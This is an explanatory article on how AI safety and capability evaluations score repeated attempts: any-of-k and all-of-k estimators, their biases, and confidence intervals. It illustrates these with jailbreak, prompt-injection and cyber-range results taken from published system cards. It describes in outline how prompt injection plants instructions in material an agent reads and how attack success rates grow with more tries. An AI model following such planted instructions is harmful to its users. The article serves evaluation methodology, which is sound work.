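# Estimating risk from repeated sampled attempts by an AI model

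## What does it mean to score a model from many attempts?

Developers and outside testers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a model the same task many times and reduce the results to one number. A tester might send a chatbot one harmful request a hundred times and count how often the safeguards fail, or start a model on the same hacking challenge ten times and check whether it ever solves it. The number can help decide whether a model is safe to release, but it can mean different things depending on how the tester counted.

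A *task* is something the model is given repeatedly in the same form, such as a harmful request, a hacking challenge or a test scenario. An *attempt* is one run of the model on a task, from a fresh start, with no memory of earlier runs. A *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In safety testing, a "success" usually means that the model did the dangerous thing. Terms vary, and both Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public AI bodies in nine countries and the EU, use "trial" for an attempt.

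### Why the same task gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. The seed is the starting number for the random picks, so the same prompt generally produces different text with a new seed.

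A model's output can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

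The company traces this to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens have almost the same score, that difference is enough to change which one ranks higher. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly (42 seconds against 26 in a test on a smaller model). A tester who reaches a model through a company's server can't see or control the load.

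Tiny differences matter more in long runs. Many tests now involve agents, which are models that repeatedly call tools such as a command line or a web browser, read the results and decide what to do next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 software bugs, ten times in each of several set-ups, for 60,000 runs in all. Scores from single passes through the bugs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce this variation.

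One pair of their runs, both at temperature 0, shows how this happens. The model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. The difference is often smaller. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes pairs of runs that use the same tools in the same order but give them different inputs. Vague instructions make runs vary more, because the agent may interpret them differently from one run to the next.

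Chance also enters from outside the model. In *ContractBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result on all three runs. Most of the disagreement came from eight tasks where timing mattered, for instance because a service limits how often an agent may call it. Three runs are too few to show that the consistent pairs are deterministic, since a task that succeeds 95% of the time will give three identical results in about 86% of cases. The test machine also matters. Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks for agents, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

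A score can change when a model grades the same attempts again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used a model to grade one fixed set of GPT-5.4 transcripts three times, and the score varied with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Rerunning the agent from scratch gave a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Some of the apparent variation in the agent may therefore come from the grader, though three repeats are too few to estimate how much.

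Testers want to use noisy results to estimate the *per-attempt success rate*, the probability *p* that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. This rate varies by task and depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, while lowering the temperature made no clear difference for Devstral-2. A tester who picks temperature 0 because it is tidier may be measuring a success rate that users never encounter.

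The last term is the *attempt budget*, the number of attempts someone can make. It applies to testers, who pay for each run, as well as to ordinary users and attackers.

### Mean, any-of-k and all-of-k

Suppose a tester gives a model three tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the model succeeds nine times on the first, once on the second and never on the third.

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts | Share of attempts that succeeded | At least one success? | Ten out of ten? |
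|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 90% | yes | no |
| B | 1 | 10% | yes | no |
| C | 0 | 0% | no | no |
| **All three** | **10 of 30** | **mean: 33%** | **any-of-10: 2/3** | **all-of-10: 0** |

The *mean* is how often a single attempt succeeds on a task picked at random from the three. The *any-of-k score*, also called pass@k, coverage or ASR@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. It is useful when someone can try *k* times and needs only one success. The *all-of-k score*, or pass^k, is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, again averaged over tasks, and it measures whether people could rely on the model every time. In the table, *k* equals the number of attempts, so both scores are simple shares of the three tasks. Estimating them for other values of *k* takes more care.

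So the same thirty attempts give 33%, 67% or 0%, depending on the scoring rule, and all three figures are correct. The gaps are large in real data too. For DeepSWE-preview in one of its set-ups, Bjarnason and colleagues report a mean of 34.4%, an any-of-5 score of 52.9% and an all-of-5 score of 15.5%. Few evaluations report all three scores, but *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations-research problems for agents, reports them for three repeated runs of one agent.

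Each summary loses information. The mean hides how successes are distributed across tasks. If the tasks had 4, 3 and 3 successes, the mean would still be 33%, but the any-of-10 score would be 3/3. The any-of-10 score treats tasks A and B the same, though one succeeded nine times as often as the other. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, object to treating an attack that works once in ten tries like one that works every time, and propose counting an attack only if it passes all *k* checks. This all-of-*k* rule suits questions about how dependable an attack is, but is less suited to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can keep trying.

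Anthropic advises engineers to use any-of-k for tools where one success is enough and all-of-k for agents that have to behave the same way each time. For safeguards, the attacker's any-of-k score and the safeguard's all-of-k score add up to 1, because the attacker fails on a request only if the safeguard blocks every attempt. If tasks A, B and C are harmful requests, the attacker's any-of-10 score is 2/3, and the safeguard's all-of-10 score, the share of requests it blocked every time, is 1/3.

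### Test result, success rate, achievable success and risk

An any-of-10 score of 2/3 comes from one set of thirty attempts. If task B has a true success rate of 10%, ten new attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and the score will then drop to 1/3 even though the model hasn't changed.

A test's observed success rate estimates an underlying probability of success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that, for attacks on chatbots, this probability only makes sense relative to a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, the conditions the attacker works under and what counts as success. They object that many studies publish the estimate without clearly defining the probability being estimated. It can also be unclear which tasks the rate is meant to cover. The US standards institute NIST separates accuracy on a test's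 fixed questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Testing only three tasks provides next to no information about a wider population, however many attempts each one gets.

A person's chance of success depends on the number of attempts they can make as well as on the success rate per attempt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a request that succeeds on 1% of attempts. Somebody who can make 90 independent attempts has about a 60% chance of at least one success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, conclude that tests with one attempt per request understate what an attacker with an automated script can do. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of the attacks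 they tried did worse than another with a single attempt per request but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A real person may also face obstacles that a tester doesn't. The provider may close their account after the third try, or they may be unable to tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one.

Risk also depends on exposure (how many people try, and how often) and severity (how much harm follows when they succeed). Sampling more attempts measures neither. A model that writes something mildly rude on every attempt scores far higher than one that gives real help with a weapon once in a thousand attempts, but hardly anybody would call the first more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity and cost separately from the success rate, and warn against reading a high score as evidence of actual harm.

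### Red-teaming and capability evaluation

Safety testers use repeated attempts mainly in two settings. One is *red-teaming*, where they play the attacker and try to get answers to requests that the developer has trained the model to refuse or has set up filters to block. Results are usually summarized as the *attack success rate* (ASR), which papers define in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as the share of attacks that succeed, whereas Nguyen and colleagues, when they allow several attempts, count the share of harmful goals for which at least one response succeeds. On the three-task table, the first definition gives 33% and the second 67%. Repetition alone can change the ASR a lot. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. Their model grader found no successes with one attempt per request, but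 with 100 attempts per request it found at least one success on half of them. A rough reading by hand put that share nearer 42%. These figures don't describe current chatbots, but they show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a dangerous task. Refusals can hide this ability, so testers may switch the safeguards off, and NAAIMES calls for them to record whether they did. Testers also try to bring out the model's abilities by adjusting prompts and settings on separate practice tasks before the final test. A typical task is a hacking challenge with a hidden string to find, which a simple program can grade. The any-of-k score suits this kind of evaluation because one genuine solution proves that the model has the ability. The score also rises with the number of attempts, so it is hard to interpret without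 *k*. NAAIMES distinguishes capability from propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and from human uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. A model that solves a hacking challenge on one attempt in ten may never try to hack anything unprompted, and it may be of little use to a novice who can't tell which of the ten attempts worked.

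## How is the chance of at least one success in k attempts estimated?

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

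any-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 30%, five attempts all fail 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of the time, so the any-of-5 score for that task is 83.2%. In practice, a tester doesn't know p, only that c of n stored attempts succeeded.

### Why the observed rate gives too low an answer

Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula in place of p gives the *plug-in* estimate, which is too low on average. As p rises, any-of-k climbs steeply and then flattens out (it is a concave function of p), so underestimating p lowers the estimate more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. Suppose a task has a true rate of 30%, and a small test shows 10% half the time and 50% the other half. The observed rate is right on average, but the plug-in any-of-5 scores are 41% and 97%, which average 69% instead of the true 83%.

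Earlier work made exactly k attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. The usual remedy is to make more than k attempts per problem. It comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The paper reports any-of-k scores for k up to 100, based on 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems.

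Chen and colleagues instead looked at every group of k attempts that could be picked from the n they had stored. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, which happens in C(n − c, k) groups. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

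Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through the case of 3 successes in 10 attempts with k = 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 21 consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 231/252, or 0.917, compared with 0.832 from the plug-in formula, 1 − 0.7^5. The chance that all three successes fall outside the chosen five is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12, and subtracting this from 1 also gives 0.917. Chen and colleagues' program multiplies factors like these one at a time to avoid computing very large numbers such as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits.

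Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true any-of-k score on average over repeated tests. Any one group is just k independent attempts, so it fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap, but averaging quantities that all have the same expected value leaves that value unchanged. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. Since C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c), the expected share of all-failure groups is

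(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − k − c)

where the sum runs over c from 0 to n − k. Its terms are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so they add up to 1 and leave (1 − p)^k.

The table compares the two estimators for ten attempts at a task with a true success rate of 30%, which makes the true any-of-5 score 0.832.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of this result | Plug-in any-of-5 | Unbiased any-of-5 |
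|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| 5 or more | 15.0% | 0.969 or more | 0.996 or more |
| **Average over all results** | | **0.760** | **0.832** |

With exactly three successes, the plug-in estimate happens to be right and the unbiased estimate is too high. An unbiased estimator is correct on average over all possible numbers of successes, but any single estimate can still be wrong.

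The plug-in's error shrinks as n grows, from about 7 points with ten attempts in this example to under 1 point with a hundred. The error is larger for rare events. A behavior that occurs on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100, but a tester who makes 100 attempts and uses the plug-in will report 47% on average. Chen and colleagues add that the same model can seem to improve just from running more attempts, which makes comparisons between laboratories unfair.

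For the all-of-k score, the plug-in estimate errs in the opposite direction. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates how often k attempts all succeed. The unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). In safety testing, both plug-in errors tend to make risk look lower than it is, because they understate attackers' strength and overstate agents' dependability.

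### What the estimator needs

The estimator needs n to be at least k because it uses groups of k attempts chosen from the n. Walder and Karkhanis show that no other formula can be correct on average for every p when n is smaller than k. Averaged over all possible results of n attempts, any estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. Estimates for k larger than n therefore need extra assumptions. When n is large enough, the direct formula is difficult to improve on. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) compared direct estimators with a fitted statistical model on three sets of test questions and two scores, and the direct estimators were more accurate in all six comparisons.

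The formula also gives the exact share of groups of k stored attempts that contain at least one success, however those attempts were produced. If 3 of 10 attempts succeeded, 91.7% of the possible groups of five contain a success, even if all three successes came before the provider updated a filter halfway through the test. Independence matters only when that figure is used as the chance of at least one success in five new attempts.

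With n equal to k there is just one group, and the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1. More attempts steady it. For a task with a 30% success rate and k = 5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 37 percentage points with 5 attempts, 21 with 10 and 13 with 20. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance:

Σ [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

Here r runs from 1 to k, and the first bracket is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r attempts. Averaging over the groups helps less when they overlap more.

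*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making 2*k* to 4*k* attempts per problem. For a set of 974 programming problems, it puts the worst-case 95% margin of error at 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. Most of that precision comes from the number of problems, and with only ten, the same calculation would give margins about ten times as wide.

### Intervals around a score

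We can get a confidence interval for any-of-5 on one task from an interval for p. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for p is about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, 3 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and at the upper end, 3 or fewer would. Because any-of-5 always rises with p, putting both ends into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives a valid interval for any-of-5, about 29% to 99.5%. This interval is so wide that the estimate of 0.917 suggests much more precision than ten attempts can give.

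A Bayesian interval starts with a *prior*, a distribution for p before any attempts, and updates it with the results. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, this prior gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 61% for p. For the chance of at least one success in 5 attempts, the interval is about 44% to 99% and the average is 82%.

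This prior favors high any-of-k scores, although it sounds neutral. Before any attempts, it implies an average score of k/(k + 1), which is 83% for k = 5 and 99% for k = 100. A tester using it to look for a rare behavior with few attempts would start by assuming that the behavior is common.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing any-of-k scores with Bayesian estimates of the success rate, because any-of-k is noisy when k is close to n. They ranked 11 models on mathematics competitions with 80 attempts per problem. In one competition, the any-of-k rankings needed about 70 attempts to settle on the reference ranking, while the Bayesian ranking needed about 44. But the reference was the ranking by mean score, which is identical to the Bayesian ranking under a uniform prior. The any-of-k rankings may have disagreed with it partly because any-of-k measures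 something different from the mean.

Their software library, scorio, can also put Bayesian intervals on any-of-k itself. In its documentation's example, a model answers one question correctly in 3 of 5 attempts and another in 4 of 5. The unbiased any-of-2 score is 0.95, while the Bayesian average is 0.84, with an interval from 0.65 to 1. The interval accounts only for random variation in the attempts at those two questions, not for uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions.

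### Averaging over tasks

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) follows the usual procedure for several tasks, applying the unbiased formula to each task separately and then averaging the scores. Tasks A, B and C from the earlier table had 9, 1 and 0 successes in ten attempts, so their any-of-5 scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average is 0.5. Pooling all thirty attempts first and applying the formula to 10 successes in 30 would give 0.89, because the formula would then treat task A's successes as if they could also occur on task C.

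The same mistake can make error bars too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks with widely varying success rates. The mean score was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while treating the 20 tasks as the units gave 7.3. More attempts at those tasks kept shrinking the first figure but did not remove the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

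A common way to get an interval is the *bootstrap*, which builds many imitation datasets by drawing from the real one with replacement and recomputes the score on each. For the interval to cover new tasks of the same kind, the tester has to redraw whole tasks, each with all its attempts. Both of Hariri and colleagues' bootstraps redraw only the attempts, so they measure how much the score would vary on the same list of tasks. That is enough if only those tasks matter, but a safety tester's fifty harmful requests usually stand in for many others. Tironi and colleagues' intervals, which do allow for the choice of tasks, were 25 to 30 points wide with 30 tasks and 5 attempts each.

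### Stopping at the first success

A tester who only wants to know whether a model can do a task may stop at the first success. With a success rate of p per attempt and a limit of K attempts, this takes (1 − (1 − p)^K) / p attempts on average. For a success rate of 30% and a limit of 10, the average is 3.2 attempts, about two-thirds fewer than the limit. For a rate of 0.1% and a limit of 100, it is 95, so stopping early makes little difference when the behavior is rare. Waiting for several successes takes even more attempts, with four successes at a 1% rate taking 400 on average. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a training method that keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct answers, simulates how many samples this takes with limits of 32, 64 and 128.

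If the tester records which attempt first solved each task, any-of-k can still be calculated for every k up to the attempt limit, as the share of tasks solved within the first k attempts. This score is noisier than one averaged over groups of k attempts, because each task contributes only a yes or a no.

The other scores are affected more. Dividing successes by attempts on each task overstates the success rate. With a true rate of 30% and a limit of 10 attempts, the result averages 51%. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt is an unbiased substitute for the mean, but it discards most of the data. The group formula also fails, because it assumes the tester fixed n in advance. If the first success comes on attempt 8, treating the record as 1 success in 8 gives an any-of-5 estimate of 62.5%, even though the first five attempts all failed.

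If testing stops at the first success, no task ever has two successes, so an all-of-k score for k above 1 can't be counted from the record. For k = 2, it can be inferred by assuming that attempts are independent. The share of tasks solved on attempt 1 minus the share solved on attempt 2 then estimates the average of p², where p is a task's chance of success on each attempt. But this assumes the repeatability that the score should test. If the tester keeps only a yes or no for each task, the mean and any-of-k for smaller values of k can't be recovered either, and the all-of-k score can no longer even be inferred this way.

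Stopping a test after a run of failures can also miss a rare success. A behavior with a 1% success rate will produce 30 failures in a row about 74% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that this can happen when a rule ends a test once the estimate looks precise, and its own rule requires stronger evidence when the observed success rate is low.

### More tasks or more attempts?

Suppose a tester can run 400 attempts and wants an any-of-5 score. The best way to divide the attempts among tasks depends on whether the score is meant to describe a wider population of tasks or only the tasks on the list. The table gives the standard error of the score in percentage points, assuming success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and attempts at each task are independent.

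| Split of 400 attempts | Error for a wider population | Error for the listed tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks × 5 attempts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 40 tasks × 10 attempts | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 20 tasks × 20 attempts | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 tasks × 40 attempts | 8.3 | 2.4 |

For estimates about a wider population of tasks, sampling more tasks reduces the error more than making extra attempts per task. Going from 80 tasks to 10 doubles the error, even though each task gets eight times as many attempts. For estimates about the listed tasks alone, extra attempts per task reduce the error a little, but the estimate covers fewer tasks. If all tasks had nearly the same success rate, more attempts per task would be the better choice in both columns.

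Using more tasks with fewer attempts each helps even more when estimating a mean score. Under the same assumptions, 400 tasks with one attempt each give a standard error of 2.5 points, against 6.8 for 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. But one attempt per task can't give an any-of-5 score. Singh and Singh (2026) explain in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that more tasks and more attempts are not substitutes, because tasks add precision while attempts per task extend the range of k that a tester can estimate directly.

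New tasks also cost money to write. If writing one costs as much as running 20 attempts, a budget worth 2,000 attempts covers 80 tasks with 5 attempts each, 66 with 10, or 50 with 20. The errors for a wider population are 4.2, 3.7 and 3.9 points respectively, so about ten attempts per task, or 2k, is a sensible choice.

The number of attempts can differ between tasks. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that for a large, fixed set of tasks, the variance of the plug-in score is lowest when each task gets attempts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where p is the task's success rate. This quantity is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 10, a task with a 5% success rate should get about four times as many attempts as one with a 0.1% rate, and about 140 times as many as one with a 50% rate, where at least one success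 in ten attempts is almost certain.

Since testers don't know p beforehand, Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Singh and Singh caution that when results determine how many attempts each task gets, the counts can't be interpreted as if n were fixed, and the analysis has to account for the allocation rule.

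## How do published evaluations combine attempts?

AI developers publish safety test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. A single card can use several scoring rules. The table lists six repeated tests from two OpenAI cards, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Test | What the model has to do | Attempts | Printed result |
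|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 3 | Mean |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 4 | Single-attempt score and any-of-4 |
| Protein binding | Pick out which designed proteins bind to a target | 4 | Any-of-4 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser component | 5 | Milestones reached in any attempt |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Refuse harmful help to an attacker who adapts | Varies | All-of-n |
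| Gray Swan prompt injection | Ignore malicious instructions hidden in material it reads | 1, 10 and 15 | Attacker's any-of-k |

### Hacking and biology tests at OpenAI

For CVE-Bench, OpenAI reports "pass@1 over 3 rollouts", which means the average success rate of a single attempt, estimated from three, though it is easy to misread as any-of-3. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the company wanted to know whether a model finds them consistently. It adds that defenders may notice an attacker who needs many tries. Those are good reasons to avoid any-of-3, but the mean doesn't measure consistency either. A mean of 60% could come from a model that always finds the same 60% of the flaws, or from one that finds every flaw 60% of the time. The all-of-3 score would be 60% for the first model and about 22% for the second.

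ExploitBench gives partial credit for each of 41 flaws, using a grading program that checks 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In July, OpenAI pooled the milestones from all five attempts. If one attempt reached six milestones and another reached four of those plus two new ones, the flaw scored 8 out of 16, although no single attempt reached more than six. By September, the rule had changed to give a flaw full marks if any attempt reached the last milestone.

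GPT-6 Astra scored 100% under the new rule. OpenAI says that changes to the scoring and the test software raised scores slightly, and that Astra may have remembered some old flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded through another that it recalled. In ExploitGym, a similar test in the same card, an attack counts only if a judge model confirms that it used the intended flaw.

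On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 challenges with four attempts each, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI describes this as the maximum accuracy that any of the four trials achieved. This could mean that a challenge counts as solved if any of its four attempts succeeds, which is an ordinary any-of-4 score, or that the score comes from the best of four complete passes through the test. The second score could be lower, since different passes can solve different challenges. The label "pass@4" suggests the first reading, but the description in the card is ambiguous.

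The protein-binding test in the July card compares an any-of-4 score with a danger threshold of 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI's argument for the threshold is about the success rate of single steps, since laboratory projects have many steps and one unreliable step can make the whole project fail. Using an any-of-4 score is cautious because it can't be lower than the mean from the same attempts, so a model that scores under 30% must also have a single-attempt mean under 30%. A score above 30% would be harder to interpret, because the mean might still be well below the threshold.

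OpenAI sometimes also takes the highest score across versions of a model. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, one version of Astra scored 0.40 and another, trained not to refuse, scored 0.35. OpenAI reported 0.40 in its table.

### Attacks on the model

A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, an automated attacker adjusts its approach as it talks to the model. With a budget of *n* attacks, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. The safeguard's score is therefore an all-of-n score, which can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. OpenAI warned in July that results vary more at high budgets, where both the model and the grader have to be right every time.

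In prompt injection, a different kind of attack, the attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. The September card reports two results that look very different. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

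Counting explains only part of the gap, because the two tests also used different attacks. A failure rate of 0.21% per query becomes about 3% over 15 independent queries. Readers who saw only the per-query rate would probably think prompt injection was nearly solved.

These results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company adjusted its refusals after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. The September figures for GPT-6 Astra therefore can't be used for the newer model.

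Anthropic has also published prompt-injection results by number of attempts. In one test from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported success rates of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15.

Readers could not have worked out the multi-attempt figures from the one-attempt figures alone. If every attack on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, practically all would have succeeded within 200 attempts. About a fifth did not, as we'd expect if some scenarios were much harder than others, though dependence between attempts could also contribute. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 3.0% at 15 attempts, compared with the reported 2.0%. We can't tell how much safer the newer model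 is by comparing 78.6% with 2.0%, because the first figure allows 200 attempts and the second only 15.

### The UK institute's network ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, mostly reports means for short hacking challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, averages five runs for recent models and ten for some older ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges.

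AISI also builds *ranges*, simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later checkpoint (a version of the model saved further along in its development) completed it in 6 of 10. That checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, its models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 2 of 10 and 7 of 10 attempts, respectively.

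All four models would get the same any-of-10 result, since each completed the range at least once. The counts are much more informative, but with ten attempts they can still vary a lot by chance. If the two Mythos versions had the same true success rate, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts). For 2 against 7, it is about 7%. The evidence that the later checkpoint is better therefore comes partly from Cooling Tower.

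AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which can distinguish models with the same number of full completions. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 without ever finishing. AISI's chart shades the range between each model's best and worst runs, which tends to widen as the number of runs grows. AISI ran several models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million, so the shaded area could narrow beyond 10 million because fewer runs remain.

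Evaluators must decide which attempts to count, as in AISI's tests on its newer range, Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Excluding the interrupted run is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model, but the same rule should apply whether a run was going well or badly. A setup error also gave both Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, so their perfect scores are for an easier task than planned. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval.

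Headlines sometimes give a best-of-k result without labeling it as one. The five hours in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* comes from the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took about 15 hours. With more runs, the fastest time would probably have been even shorter, but the median would have stayed about the same.

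### "Solved at least once"

Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and devices. It also solved 7 of 11 multi-stage scenarios and all 22 medium and hard tasks in a set of shorter exercises. These any-of-*k* results are hard to interpret because Irregular doesn't report *k*, the number of attempts at each challenge.

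Irregular does report average success rates beside some of these counts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64% of the multi-stage scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts. If each scenario has equal weight in that average, the success rate on the seven solved scenarios was about 44%. The model also solved 22 of 22 shorter exercises at least once, but its success rate on tasks about avoiding detection was 56%.

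The FrontierCyber figures also take a maximum over *harnesses*, the software that gives a model tools and feeds back the results. Irregular reports the success rate with whichever harness did best. This makes sense for estimating what a capable attacker could achieve, but a model tested with five harnesses has more chances to score well than one tested with two.

Two months later, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Sol's score had risen from 10% to 15% overall, and from 6% to 17% on challenges rated hard. Irregular doesn't explain the change, which could come from new challenges, revised difficulty ratings, more attempts or a better harness. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on the same version of the test, but a reader who took each model's score from its own report would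 conclude that Astra solved about four times as large a share.

The shorter exercises show that counting tasks solved "at least once" can even reverse a ranking. Astra solved 20 of the 22, two fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol had in July. But when Irregular ran the models side by side, Astra had the higher average in two of three areas (100% against 94%, and 100% against 85%) and tied in the third. Astra may have had fewer attempts at the hardest tasks, or Sol may have been lucky in July, but we can't tell without the number of attempts for each task.

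### What is being counted?

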